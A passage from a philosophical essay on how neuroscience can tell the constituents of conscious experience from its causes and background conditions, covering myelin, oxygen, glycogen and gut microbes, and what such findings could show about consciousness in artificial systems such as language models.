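Miller had earlier thought that no combination of recording, silencing and stimulating would solve the problem. The tower led him to change his mind in part, because a researcher could also play the game in reverse:

1. Record from the brain to find every activity that closely follows the experience.
2. Silence all of them, along with looser correlates and the other links in the causal chain, but leave whatever keeps the person conscious in general.
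3. Release and activate the close correlates one at a time, and check whether the experience occurs.

Activating U now does nothing, because A and B are silent and cannot respond. Activating either A or B produces the experience, but activating D does not. A researcher using this strategy therefore avoids counting U as a constituent, and in this example she also finds both constituents, provided that she activates each one alone. If she left A on while she tried B, B would seem to add nothing.

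No one can do this in people yet. The nearest technique is *optogenetics*, in which researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light can excite or silence them within a fraction of a second. They have used it in mice and can use it in flies, but Miller thinks harmless use in humans is a very long way off. His argument also applies only to neurons that excite others and become more active during the experience. Some neurons in the visual areas V4 and MT instead fire less when a person or animal sees the image that normally makes those neurons fire most.

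The strategy also depends on the person being able to report the experience. If D helps to store what the person saw long enough to describe it, silencing D could prevent the report without preventing the experience. A report of a face after activating A would then be much better evidence than the lack of a report after activating U.

### Constituents that no experiment finds

Either A or B was enough in the example, but redundancy can take another form. Suppose that both still help to make up the experience in a normal brain, but only A is enough for it, and without A it never occurs. The reverse game would then give different results:

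| Activated while the rest are silent | If either A or B is enough | If only A is enough |
|---|---|---|
| U | No experience | No experience |
| A | Experience | Experience |
| B | Experience | No experience |
| D | No experience | No experience |
| A and B | Experience | Experience |
| A and D | Experience | Experience |

In the right-hand column, B gives the same results as D. Neither produces the experience on its own or changes it when added to A. Miller therefore concludes that the strategy can find some constituents but not the boundary of the whole set.

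Miller considers redundancy very likely within a single region, where thousands or even millions of neurons may make up an experience that doesn't need every one of them. No single neuron would be enough, so a researcher would have to activate groups. Stimulating perhaps a few hundred neurons in MT, an area that responds to motion, can bias a monkey's judgment of which way something is moving. Miller warns that this doesn't mean only a few hundred neurons make up the experience of motion. A few neurons may be able to tip the balance between large, closely matched populations without making up what the animal sees.

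Jakob Hohwy objected to Miller that researchers need not worry about missing constituents like B in the right-hand column. If silencing B never changes the experience, he argued, whether to include it is a "difference-without-a-difference". Miller replies that it would still matter to the *science* of consciousness, because researchers would want to know whether a state has redundant constituents, and whether the redundancy depends on how many neurons are active, where they are or the order in which they are silenced.

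The reply works when either population is enough, because experiments can then reveal the redundancy, and a person who had lost A would depend on B. It is much less convincing when only A is enough. A brick that bears no load is still part of a wall, but we can see where the wall ends, and we have no comparable way to tell that B belongs to the experience and D doesn't. Accounts that define constituents by minimal sufficient sets, such as Harbecke's, would exclude B. The No De-Coupling theory seems to exclude it too, since A is coupled to the experience without help from B. To call B a constituent anyway, Miller needs an account of constitution that doesn't depend on making a difference, which he does not supply.

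### Whether isolation changes the constituents

Even a positive result might mislead. When a researcher silences most of the normal activity and activates U, the brain might reorganise so that U directly makes up the experience. The experiment would then identify a constituent of the experience in the reorganised brain, but not in an ordinary one. Miller calls this *radical* multiple realisability and thinks it very unlikely. The brain can rearrange its maps of the body after losing input from a limb, but this takes days or weeks, whereas the reorganisation here would have to be almost instantaneous.

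However, isolation could change the result without any rewiring. A may need working connections to other populations to function normally. If so, activating A while they are silent would produce nothing, and the researcher would wrongly exclude it. If she let the other populations work again, she could not tell whether they were constituents or only supports. Miller acknowledges this difficulty and therefore says his strategy only "arguably" identifies constituents.

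A similar problem arises if the experience depends on neurons firing in time with each other, or on signals passing back and forth between areas. A researcher could disrupt the timing and see whether the experience stopped, but that wouldn't show that every neuron taking part in the rhythm is a constituent. To test that, she would need to silence and activate the neurons separately, which brings back the same difficulties.

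Integrated information theory raises a more basic objection. Roughly, it identifies the basis of an experience with the set of elements whose causal interactions form the most integrated whole. An element that is inactive but able to respond can matter as much as one that is active. Silencing D so that it can't respond is therefore different from leaving it at rest, and could change the experience if D belongs to the set. The theory implies that adding an element to the set or removing one must change the experience at least a little. Miller points out that this is testable in principle. If researchers found the set and could remove an element without changing the experience, the theory would be wrong. But they would have to detect very small changes in experience, which is difficult when they rely on what people report.

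### Looking for difference-makers

Some philosophers respond by asking for less than Miller does. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, propose that researchers search for *difference-makers* instead of neural correlates. Difference-making relates four things, where correlation relates two, because one pattern of brain activity *rather than another* makes the person have one experience *rather than another*. For example, one change in a population of face neurons might make a face look young rather than mature, and a different change in the same population might make it look friendly rather than suspicious.

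They think the search for correlates encourages a mistaken picture of consciousness, which they compare to a Lite-Brite, a children's toy in which coloured pegs fit into a box with a light inside. Each peg determines the colour at one spot, whatever the other pegs are doing, and a brighter bulb brightens all the spots alike. Similarly, researchers often assume that:

- the neural basis of one experience doesn't depend on what else the person is experiencing;
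- each kind of experience has a single neural basis in a normal human brain;
- that basis stays the same when the person's overall state changes, for instance from wakefulness to dreaming.

Klein and colleagues expect the brain to be less tidy. They imagine someone who feels a suffocating paranoia only when he believes the police are at the door and has also taken marijuana. If experiences often depend on such combinations, activating one population while the rest are silent is a poor way to find out what that population normally does. Miller's strategy is therefore most reliable if the brain is fairly like a Lite-Brite.

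Klein and colleagues recommend genetics as the model for a better approach to consciousness. Geneticists first catalogued what made a difference to what, and then looked for a theory that explained the catalogue. For example, a single mutation can cause lung infections and infertility, and give a person a 50% chance of having the heart on the right side of the body. These effects seem unrelated until one learns that the mutation affects cilia, tiny hairs that help clear the airways and help establish left and right in an embryo.

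An obvious objection is that difference-makers are too easy to find, since a ripe banana in good light makes a difference to whether someone sees yellow. Klein and colleagues consider restricting the search to constituents, but prefer to include every difference-maker and compare how informative each one is. The banana is less informative than activity in V4, an area involved in seeing colour, because the same banana can look different under different lights and may make no difference to someone who isn't paying attention.

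This handles the redundant populations well, since the catalogue can record that A makes a difference to the experience only when B is silent. But U also makes a difference, and it may be just as informative as A and B if it controls them precisely. Mckilliam, who otherwise supports the approach, thinks researchers should therefore keep the distinction between causes and constituents. The two projects are compatible, because a full catalogue would also record that U makes no difference when A and B are silent. Miller's strategy is designed to find this result, and a researcher could use it to place U upstream even if Klein and colleagues don't call for that step.

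In 2012 the philosopher Joseph Neisser suggested a simpler change. He argued that experiments in this field are designed to find causally relevant mechanisms, so the first C in "NCC" might as well stand for "causes". *Neural correlates and causal mechanisms* (2012), a reply to him, welcomes more philosophy of science in the field but maintains that the orthodox definition has more resources than he allows. Neisser's reading suits experiments that silence or stimulate the brain, but U also causes the experience, so researchers would still have to say which causes they are looking for. In *The neural correlates of consciousness* (2015), Hohwy and Bayne start by separating the correlates central to the science from more peripheral ones, and their subtitle names causes, confounds and constituents. That keeps a distinction Neisser's relabelling would blur, but drawing it in a particular brain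 would still take experiments of the kind Miller describes.

### Whether the last link is causal

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and learned that seeing a face depends directly on A and B, they would still not know whether A and B *constitute* the experience or *cause* it. Kriegel and Kozuch (2015), in *Correlation, Causation, Constitution*, note that even a perfect neural correlate would leave this question open. Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, argues that perhaps no experiment could settle it.

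Kriegel lists six explanations of the correlation. Brain activity might cause consciousness, consciousness might cause the brain activity, or some third thing might cause both, as collisions between ice and water particles in a cloud cause both lightning and thunder. The other three replace causing with constituting, as when shoplifting constitutes breaking the law. He concentrates on whether brain activity causes consciousness or constitutes it. He associates constitution with materialism, the view that consciousness is nothing over and above the activity. He associates causation with a moderate form of dualism, on which consciousness is something further that the activity produces by a law of nature.

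Timing may not distinguish constituents from causes, even though a cause usually comes before its effect and a constituent occurs at the same time as what it constitutes. The brain is always changing. Suppose it is in state N₁ at one moment and in state N₂ an instant later, just as an experience begins. If N₁ regularly leads to N₂, the recordings fit both a materialist's claim that N₂ constitutes the experience and a dualist's claim that N₁ caused it.

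It is also hard to say exactly when an experience begins. Researchers must rely on the person noticing it, and noticing takes time, so they would have to subtract the delay. They could measure the delay by timing the brain activity behind the noticing. But noticing is itself a conscious state, so they would have to allow for a further delay if that activity causes the noticing, but not if it constitutes it. To correct the timing, they would therefore already need to know whether the activity causes or constitutes a conscious state, which is the kind of question the timing was supposed to help settle.

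Another possible test is to look for intermediate steps between the brain activity and the experience, which would suggest causation. Striking a match lights it through a series of chemical reactions, while nothing comes between H₂O and water. Kriegel replies that dualists such as Chalmers treat consciousness as a fundamental feature of the world, like a particle's charge. Causal links at the most fundamental level have no intermediate steps, so these dualists and the materialists both expect researchers to find none.

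This also weakens Baumgartner and Casini's argument that only constitution explains why the coupling never breaks. For consciousness, a dualist can instead explain it by a law of nature that ties every change in experience to a change in the brain. Experimenters can't suspend such a law to test whether experience could then change without a change in the brain.

Materialists can still appeal to simplicity, because materialism needs only one kind of thing and dualism needs two. Kriegel accepts that simpler hypotheses are sometimes more probable. For example, humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which more likely evolved once in a common ancestor than twice independently. That example concerns the number of *events* of a familiar kind, whereas materialists and dualists disagree about how many *kinds* of thing exist. Kriegel sees no clear reason to think the world contains as few kinds as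 possible. He says he isn't entirely persuaded by his own conclusion, and allows that someone may yet think of an experiment he cannot imagine.

His argument leaves part of Miller's project intact. Materialists and dualists can agree that U differs from A and B, because silencing A and B stops U from having any effect on the experience. Neither side expects to find another activity between A and the experience that could be silenced. Researchers can therefore look for the activities an experience depends on most directly, whether those are its constituents or only its last causes.

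## Blood, oxygen, myelin and other disputed parts

Miller's example included only populations of neurons, which a researcher could in principle silence or stimulate one at a time. But neurons soon stop firing without oxygen and glucose, and many carry signals quickly only because glia have insulated their fibres. The currents in active tissue also create weak electric fields that reach neighbouring cells. Craver's test is least reliable for factors like these, and can wrongly count them as parts of a mechanism or exclude them when they are parts.

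### Myelin and candles

Myelin is a fatty sheath that glia wrap around an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes. Mckilliam points out that removing the sheath slows the spikes, but that spikes have no detectable effect on how well it insulates. Myelin therefore passes the bottom-up half of the test and fails the top-down half, as a bicycle's bottom bracket does. He still counts it as a component of the neurons that have it, because it is neither a cause nor an effect of their firing and doesn't seem to enable it.

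That last point is true of neurons in general, since many have no myelin. But an axon that normally has a myelin sheath may stop conducting altogether if the sheath is lost, as can happen in multiple sclerosis. Myelin can be as necessary as oxygen for getting a signal to the far end of such an axon.

The result also depends on how long the phenomenon lasts. A single spike does not change the myelin sheath, but months of practising a skill can change the myelin on the fibres involved. Myelin may therefore pass in both directions if Ψ is learning to play the piano, but it fails the top-down half if Ψ is hearing a single note.

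Mckilliam's example of the opposite error is a candle burning in a room. Lighting the candle lowers the oxygen level in the room, and changing the oxygen level changes the flame. Yet most people would call the oxygen a background condition for the burning rather than a part of it. Craver's original test can exclude the oxygen only by requiring components to be inside the system, since the air across the room is not inside the flame.

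A rule about location is less help with the oxygen that has reached the flame. That oxygen is combining with the wax vapour, and a chemist would list it among the reactants. The same problem arises in the brain, because the oxygen that matters to a neuron is in a nearby blood vessel or in the cell itself. The rule therefore excludes the air in the room but not the oxygen in the blood.

### Fuel as a component

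Klein (2018), in *Mechanisms, resources, and background conditions*, suggests that the boundary is hard to draw because philosophers have overlooked a type of component. A car may overheat because its thermostat has stuck or because its coolant is contaminated. The thermostat is what Klein calls a *mechanical part*, and the coolant is a *resource*, something that mechanical parts use while doing their jobs. He counts both as components and separates both from background conditions. The typical differences are:

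| | Mechanical part | Resource | Background condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in a car | Fuel injector | Petrol | Gravity |
| Does each individual piece matter? | Yes | No, only the amount | No, only the amount |
| How many other things does it affect? | Few | Many | Many |
| Would another material do? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Does it vary during the phenomenon? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does changing it have graded, predictable effects? | Yes | Yes | No, things just break down |
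| Does it pass Craver's test? | Yes | Yes | No |

Klein's main biological case is glycogen, a store of glucose that the brain keeps largely in astrocytes, which are star-shaped glia. Forming long-term memories uses up this glycogen, and depleting it experimentally causes amnesia, so it passes Craver's test in both directions. Larger shortages cause larger memory deficits, and giving glucose to elderly people, who tend to have less of it, improves their memory. Klein concludes that glycogen is a resource for forming memories, and therefore a component, and that it looks like a background condition only because many processes use it and no particular molecule of it matters.

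Myelin fits his description of a mechanical part fairly well. It stays in place, does one main job for one stretch of axon, and could presumably be made of some other insulator. Klein also asks why people count the insulation as part of a wire when only the copper carries the current. He answers that insulated wires are common and important in circuits, so it is useful to treat each one as a unit. That is a good reason to put myelin in a diagram of a neuron, but a weaker reason to think that an experience consists partly of myelin.

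Klein accepts that the categories depend on what one is explaining. Oxygen is a background condition for striking a match but a resource in steelmaking, where he distinguishes two methods by whether they use air or pure oxygen. A mechanic can ignore engine oil from day to day, but over longer periods it degrades with use and behaves more like a resource. The oxygen supply seems to be a background condition when a healthy person looks at a picture, since it stays sufficient throughout. When somebody faints, a drop in the brain's oxygen supply explains the loss of consciousness, so oxygen is closer to being a resource.

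Klein thinks this relativity is harmless as long as the categories are clear once researchers have chosen a phenomenon. *Causal selection in context* (2025) casts some doubt on that by arguing that explanatory aims and the causes researchers select depend on each other. If so, a researcher can't always settle the aim first and then use it to decide which parts count, because her view of which parts are interesting has already influenced the aim.

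### Parts that distinguish one experience from another

Chalmers's distinction between the core and total neural correlate left open how to tell which parts belong to the core. Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, proposes that the core is whatever distinguishes one conscious state from another, such as seeing motion from seeing red.

Block's proposal for seeing motion is activity in the motion area MT, together with signals passing back and forth between MT and earlier visual areas. Damage to MT on both sides of the brain can leave people unable to see motion, and magnetic pulses to MT make people see moving flashes of light. In an experiment by Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh, people received one pulse to MT and another to the earlier area V1. When the pulse to V1 came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the pulse to MT, all of them said the flashes were mostly stationary.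 The delay matches the time signals take to return from MT to V1, so Block infers that seeing the flashes move depends on that feedback as well as on MT.

Oxygen is not part of the core under this rule, because seeing motion and seeing red both need it. Myelin might be, at least in some places, because the feedback has to arrive within a few hundredths of a second and myelin affects how fast it travels. If damage to the myelin on the fibres that carry this feedback made moving flashes look stationary, then myelin there would make a difference to which experience a person has. The experiment with magnetic pulses did not test this.

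However, Block's rule gives different answers for different contrasts. Oxygen distinguishes being awake from having fainted, but not seeing motion from seeing red. The rule therefore gives no reason to leave oxygen out of the core when we are asking what makes somebody conscious at all. It is better at sorting the parts behind particular contents than the parts behind consciousness in general.

To find the *total* correlate, Block asks what could be removed from a normal brain without removing the experience. He suspects one could remove the areas that make an experience available for reasoning and report. Surgeons have tried something similar in monkeys, removing frontal, parietal and some temporal areas from one hemisphere and cutting off visual input to the other. The monkeys stopped responding to what was in front of them, but if the emotional areas of the damaged hemisphere were intact,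 they still moved their eyes and heads as though looking around. Block treats this as a sign that some visual experience may have survived, though eye movements alone are weak evidence. Removing the oxygen supply would end the experience, so oxygen is part of the total correlate even when it is not in the core.

### Switches and volume knobs

Specificity seems a promising way to distinguish a mechanism's fuel from its parts. Mckilliam's radio example combines two kinds of specificity. One is about how many *other* things a cause affects, which distinguishes the radio's switch from the mains supply. The other is about how finely a cause controls the effect in question, which distinguishes the volume knob from the switch.

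Fine control can be put into numbers. Suppose an experimenter chooses a setting of the cause *C* at random and then observes the effect *E*. A common measure is how much the setting reduces her uncertainty about the effect:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

Here H(E) is her uncertainty about the effect before she knows the setting, and H(E | C) is her uncertainty once she knows it, both in bits. If a knob has eight equally likely settings and each gives a different loudness, the result is 3 bits. The switch gives 1 bit, since the sound is either on or off. The mains also gives 1 bit, so this measure doesn't distinguish it from the switch.

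Oxygen shows how much the answer depends on the range of settings. Suppose the experimenter can set a person's blood oxygen to any of eight levels, and the person is unconscious at the lowest two and unaffected at the other six. If she chooses among all eight, the measure is about 0.81 bits. If she uses only the upper six, it is zero. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* handles a similar problem in genetics by measuring only over biologically possible states. DNA and messenger RNA then rank as the most specific causes of a protein's sequence. For the brain, researchers would have to decide whether the possible states include fainting or standing on a high mountain.

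A graded measure gives a yes-or-no boundary only if somebody chooses a cut-off or the scores fall into two clearly separate groups. A wide gap between the scores of neurons and those of everything else would be a natural boundary, but glycogen makes such a gap less likely. Klein reports that, within a certain range, each level of glucose corresponds roughly to a different efficiency of long-term potentiation. Eight such levels would give about 3 bits, as many as the volume knob, so fine control doesn't reliably distinguish a mechanism's fuel from its working parts.

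Woodward also compares causes by *stability*, the range of circumstances in which a cause still has its effect. But stability favours the wrong parts. Cutting off the brain's oxygen stops experience in practically any person in any conscious state, whereas activity in the face area affects how faces look only when the person is conscious and much else is working. Oxygen is thus a much more stable cause than activity in the face area, though a much less specific one.

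### Comparing the verdicts

Even spiking includes several candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* notes that neuroscientists usually focus on a neuron's firing rate, which is only one of many properties that might matter. Which electrical property best explains consciousness remains an open question, and the answer affects other possible parts, such as myelin. A delay of a few milliseconds along a poorly insulated axon could change an experience if exact timing matters, but may make no difference if only the rate does.

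Astrocytes are harder to classify than their glycogen. Besides storing glycogen, they take up glutamate after neurons release it, and they release chemicals that affect neurons. An astrocyte could therefore be part of the mechanism even though the glycogen inside it is a resource. To find out, a researcher would have to change an astrocyte's signals while keeping its supply of fuel constant.

Such experiments might show that a picture changes the astrocytes' signals, and that these signals alter what a person sees by altering how neurons fire. The 2021 test could then count the signals as constituents, because they lie between the picture and the report. The No De-Coupling theory would exclude them if a set of neurons was enough to track every change in the experience. The two accounts would then classify the signals differently given the same results, so more experiments of this kind would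 not settle the matter.

Local electric fields raise the same problem and are also hard to manipulate separately, because changing the currents in a group of neurons changes the field around them. An effect on perception could then come from either. A researcher could apply a field from outside, or cancel the natural one while leaving the rest of the cells' activity unchanged. The matching condition matters here because an artificial field much stronger than the brain's own might change what a person sees even if the natural field never does.

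In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict from Craver, Mckilliam or Klein. The others are inferences from the definitions. The phenomenon is a healthy person seeing a face for a second or two, unless a row names a different one. "Not established" means that the part seems to fail at least one of the 2021 experiments, which doesn't rule it out as part of the mechanism.

| Part | Craver's 2007 test | The 2021 test | No De-Coupling theory | Klein's categories |
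|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in face-selective neurons | Probably pass | Probably pass | Constituents, if they belong to a minimal set that tracks the experience | Activity of mechanical parts |
| Myelin, in carrying one spike | Fails top-down* | Not established | Excluded if the set includes the currents in the axon | Mechanical part |
| Extra blood flow, in a mental task | Excluded* | Not established | Excluded | Resource, if the amount affects the task |
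| Oxygen supply | Passes if seeing changes it and its loss counts as a relevant change | Not established | Excluded | Background condition |
| Astrocytes' glycogen, in forming memories | Passes* | Not established | Probably excluded | Resource* |
| Astrocytes' signals to neurons | Pass if they follow and alter the experience | Pass if they lie between picture and report | Excluded if they act only through neurons in the set | Activity of mechanical parts |
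| Local electric fields | Pass if they follow and alter the experience | Pass if natural-strength fields alter the report | Excluded if they act only through neurons in the set | Unclear |

The No De-Coupling column is the strictest, but its exclusions depend on the assumption that researchers have already found all the neurons that matter. Klein's categories are the most inclusive because they count a resource as a component. Someone who says that glucose "is not part of the mechanism" may only mean that it is not a mechanical part, which Klein would accept.

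### Gut microbes

If glycogen can pass Craver's test, so can things much further from the neurons. In *Beyond the 'second brain'*, Gou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use mutual manipulability to argue that gut microbes are constituents of some kinds of cognition, namely sensing the state of one's body and judging quickly whether something is good or threatening. They don't extend the claim to language, abstract reasoning or memory for events, and they still treat the brain as the hub of conscious experience.

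Gou and colleagues' bottom-up evidence includes the finding that mice raised without microbes show abnormal anxiety-like behaviour, which a transplant of gut microbes can reverse. Animals with few or no microbes of their own developed anxiety-like behaviour and lost interest in pleasures within weeks of receiving microbes from people with depression. Reducing the variety of microbes with antibiotics or a sugary diet weakened the coordination between slow and fast rhythms in the prefrontal cortex within 72 hours. As top-down evidence, they point out that stress alters the movement and acidity of the gut, which in turn changes the mix of microbes.

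The microbes are inside the body, so they seem to pass the 2007 test. But the bottom-up and top-down evidence match poorly, because raising a mouse without microbes is a far bigger change than stress produces. It also disturbs the development of the brain, so the adult's anxiety may be a lasting result of how the brain grew. The top-down evidence could also be ordinary feedback, in which a frightened animal's nerves change its gut, the gut changes the microbes, and the microbes' products later affect the brain.

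Gou and colleagues know that influencing cognition is not the same as being part of it, and they propose five further criteria. A constituent should:

- be inside the body;
- be present continuously;
- take part in several of the body's regulatory systems at once;
- make a continuing contribution to the bodily organisation that cognition depends on;
- be indispensable for normal development.

These five criteria exclude light and room temperature. They also exclude tapeworms, which aren't needed for normal development. But the liver and heart seem to meet all five. Gou and colleagues say that no single criterion is enough and that microbes are distinctive because they meet so many together, but this does little to distinguish microbes if other organs do the same.

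They also hold that a constituent's contribution should not be easy to replace without altering how the cognitive process comes about, and this requirement counts against the microbes. They report that giving animals butyrate, a chemical that gut bacteria make, can restore the function of prefrontal neurons and improve behaviour without adding any bacteria. If butyrate can replace the microbes' contribution, the microbes look more like a source of the chemical than a constituent of the process.

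Gou and colleagues would regard the case for constitution as weaker if blocking the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, failed to abolish the microbes' effects on cognition. Many of the microbes' signals reach the brain through this nerve, and some microbial products activate it within seconds to minutes. But we would also expect blocking the nerve to abolish the effects if the microbes were only causes. For example, cutting the optic nerve stops pictures from affecting what a person sees, even though the pictures aren't part of seeing.

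A better experiment would reproduce the nerve's normal signals in an animal without microbes. If the animal then behaved as usual, the microbes would be upstream of the bodily feeling, like population U in Miller's example. They might still be constituents of a longer process, such as one that runs from eating a meal to feeling content. If the meal produces the feeling partly through the microbes, they lie between that process's input and output.

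## What a result about brains would show about an artificial system

A part of the brain, like the gut microbes, can be a constituent of one phenomenon and not of another. We therefore can't infer much about artificial systems from a result about brains until we know which phenomenon the result concerns.

### The same parts in four phenomena

Suppose a researcher shows someone a picture of a face. She could study how the person reports the face, how the person discriminates it from a house (by pointing, say), what keeps the person awake, or what makes up the person's experience of the face. The evidence from recording, stimulation and brain damage suggests roughly these verdicts:

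| Part | Reporting the face aloud | Discriminating it from a house | Being awake | Experiencing the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas that control speech | Constituent | Not a constituent, if the person points | Not a constituent | Probably not a constituent |
| Right face area | Constituent | Probably a constituent | Not a constituent | Probably a constituent of how the face looks |
| V1 | Constituent | Constituent, though some discrimination survives without it | Not a constituent | Disputed |
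| Prefrontal cortex | Constituent | Constituent, at least in hard tasks | Disputed | Disputed |
| Brainstem nuclei that maintain wakefulness | Background condition | Background condition | Constituent | Disputed |

The entry for V1 under discrimination reflects blindsight, a condition in which some people with damage to V1 guess better than chance about things they say they can't see.

An engineer who wants a machine to tell faces from houses needs something that performs the function of the face area, but nothing that performs the function of the brainstem nuclei. Image-recognition software has worked for years without the latter. If she wants the machine to experience the face, she has to use the last column, which is the least certain.

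Artificial systems can show the same dependence more cleanly, because their designers know how the parts are connected. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small software agents that moved around a grid, saw a blurred cue, chose which of two cues it was and then bet on the choice. Each agent had a workspace that passed information to its other parts, and a *self-model* that compressed its internal state into a summary. Phua trained 20 versions and tested each with and without the self-model. Accuracy hardly changed, at 88.5% with it and 88.2% without. But agents were more confident about a correct choice than about an incorrect one 92% of the time with the self-model and 50% of the time without it, which is chance.

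The self-model is therefore part of the mechanism for judging confidence but not of the mechanism for choosing. Phua compares the result to blindsight and takes it to support higher-order theories, though he says the agents are not conscious. The support is weak because he wired the agents so that confidence depended only on the self-model and choices bypassed it, which almost guaranteed that removing the self-model would have this effect.

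### Measuring experience

The last column of the table is so uncertain partly because researchers have to infer what people experience. Top-down and bottom-up experiments on consciousness both need a measure of experience, which is hard to choose without already having some view of what consciousness is.

Researchers usually measure consciousness by what people say. Anything that gives the right answers does well on this measure, whatever it is made of, so the measure favours the view that consciousness depends on what a system does. Other measures favour brains. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) discuss Anthropic's language model Claude in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They point out that a resting brain's spontaneous activity has signatures of consciousness, which sleep, anaesthesia and brain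 injury disrupt. Claude only responds to text and has no such spontaneous activity, so a researcher who relied on these signatures would have ruled it out before doing any experiment.

Block raised a related worry in 1995, which Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long recall in the same collection of commentaries. He separated *phenomenal consciousness*, what it is like to have an experience, from *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report. People might have experiences they can't report, perhaps because they forget them too quickly. If so, researchers who rely on reports would find the mechanism for access and miss part of the mechanism for experience. Other researchers, including some who defend global workspace theory, deny that consciousness involves anything beyond access.

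Scientists can sometimes improve a measure without knowing the right answers in advance. The makers of early thermometers had little to check them against except people's sense of hot and cold. Once thermometers agreed with each other better than people's sensations did, scientists could use them to correct the sensations. Consciousness researchers can do something similar. They can start with healthy adults whose reports nobody doubts, find brain activity that accompanies those reports, and use it to assess people who can't answer.

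The *perturbational complexity index* is a measure of this sort. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response from the scalp and calculate how far a computer can compress the recording. The response is more complex in conscious people than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

Phua tried a version of this measure on his agents, injecting noise into them and compressing the activity that followed. Agents with a global workspace scored lower than simpler agents, although global workspace theorists would count the workspace as evidence of consciousness. Phua suggests that a workspace can make many computations depend on the same shared information, which makes the activity more repetitive and easier to compress. His agents are tiny and his measure is only modelled on the one for brains, so the result doesn't count against the original measure. But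 it suggests that the link between complexity and consciousness may depend on how brains are organised.

When two thermometers disagree, we can test both in boiling water. Researchers can't check measures of consciousness in machines this way, because there is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious. If a machine's complexity score conflicts with its report, researchers can't tell which one to correct.

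Dehaene and Naccache suggest giving machines the tests already used on people. In one of these, trace conditioning, a person learns that one stimulus predicts another. People can learn this without awareness if the two stimuli overlap in time, but they need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two. Researchers at Anthropic devised a rough equivalent for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. Early results suggested that suppressing what may be the model's workspace impaired its predictions when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

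If several tests of this kind gave the same result, that would be good evidence that a model does something that only conscious processing does in people. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether doing it is enough for experience, and better versions of the same tests would not settle that disagreement.

The same problem arises when we start from a theory instead of a test. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, observes that most theories of consciousness were designed for brains, so anyone who applies one to a language model has to make controversial choices, such as what counts as a workspace. Some researchers combine many theories into a single probability that a system is conscious. Hoel reports that the latest such estimates range from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

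### Replaceable constituents and missing background conditions

Even if researchers solved these problems and established that a certain kind of neural activity is a constituent of experience, it would not follow that a conscious machine must have that activity. A test for constituents identifies parts of the system under study, but doesn't show whether something else could play the same role. Copper is a constituent of most household wiring, for example, but aluminium also carries current. This is another case of multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that many philosophers think mental states such as pain can also be multiply realised.

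A machine may also need some things that are only background conditions in the brain. An engineer who works on jet engines may treat the oxygen in the air as a background condition because it is always there. A rocket that leaves the atmosphere has to carry oxygen or another chemical that does the same job, while an electric motor needs neither. We can't infer whether a new kind of engine will need oxygen or a substitute from the fact that oxygen is a background condition for a jet engine.

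Butlin and his co-authors see this as a weakness in using theories of consciousness to assess AI, a method some of them have advocated. Theories such as global workspace theory mainly explain how conscious states in humans differ from unconscious ones, so they can leave out what the two share, even if consciousness depends on it.

The gap is easy to see in terms of probabilities. Let W stand for having a working global workspace and L for being alive. Experiments on people provide evidence about these two quantities:

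P(experience | W and L)

P(experience | not W, and L)

To judge a language model that has a workspace, we would need to know a third:

P(experience | W, and not L)

No experiment on living people bears directly on the third, because L is true in all of them. Comparing two living brains therefore couldn't show that consciousness depends on being alive, even if it does. Cutting off a brain's oxygen until its cells die wouldn't help either, because the workspace would stop working too.

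The same limit applies to every test for constituents, including the No De-Coupling theory. A set of neural activities might account for every change in experience that anyone has produced, but all of those changes were in living brains. This is not evidence that life matters to consciousness, because everything known to be conscious is also made largely of water, and few people think a conscious machine would have to be made largely of water.

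### Replacing neurons one at a time

Philosophers have tried to fill the gap with a thought experiment in which somebody's neurons gradually give way to electronics. Chalmers published a well-known version in 1995, the *fading qualia* argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
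2. They go on until only chips are left. The person behaves and talks as before throughout, because each chip does what its neuron did.
3. If the person has no experience at the end, it must have vanished suddenly or faded.
4. It is implausible that replacing a single neuron could make all of a person's experience vanish.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person had only a faint experience of red while sincerely describing it as vivid. The person would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers also finds implausible.
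6. So the experience probably remains, and a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain is conscious too.

This resembles a bottom-up experiment. The surgeons change what the parts are made of and observe whether the person's report changes. In a real bottom-up experiment, however, the result could go either way. When Rangarajan and colleagues passed a current through the right face area, their patients might have noticed nothing. In Chalmers's case the report can't change, because the chips reproduce everything that leads up to it. Both hypotheses therefore predict the result with certainty:

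P(same report | experience remains) = P(same report | experience fades) = 1

A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who carried out the operation and heard the patient say "I feel fine" would learn that the chips worked but would learn nothing about the patient's experience.

A biological theorist could still hold that experience helps to cause reports in an ordinary brain. On this view, the chips would cause the reports instead, and the unchanged reports would mask the loss of experience, just as steady blood plasma masks the loss of a kidney.

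The argument therefore depends on step 5, not on the report. People can be wrong about their own minds. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they chose, and may explain why they preferred the one they were given. A defender of Chalmers can reply that these people have missed some piece of information, whereas the half-replaced person has missed nothing and reasons as well as before. That does make the mistake stranger than any familiar one. But the biological view implies that people would make this mistake if anybody performed the operation, and nobody has, so the fact that we don't see it in ordinary life is weak evidence against the view. The argument shows that the biological view has a strange implication, but doesn't refute it.

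The operation may also be impossible. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a neuron's function is much richer than turning incoming spikes into outgoing ones. To replace one completely, a chip might have to:

- detect and release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue and carries signals between blood vessels and nerve fibres;
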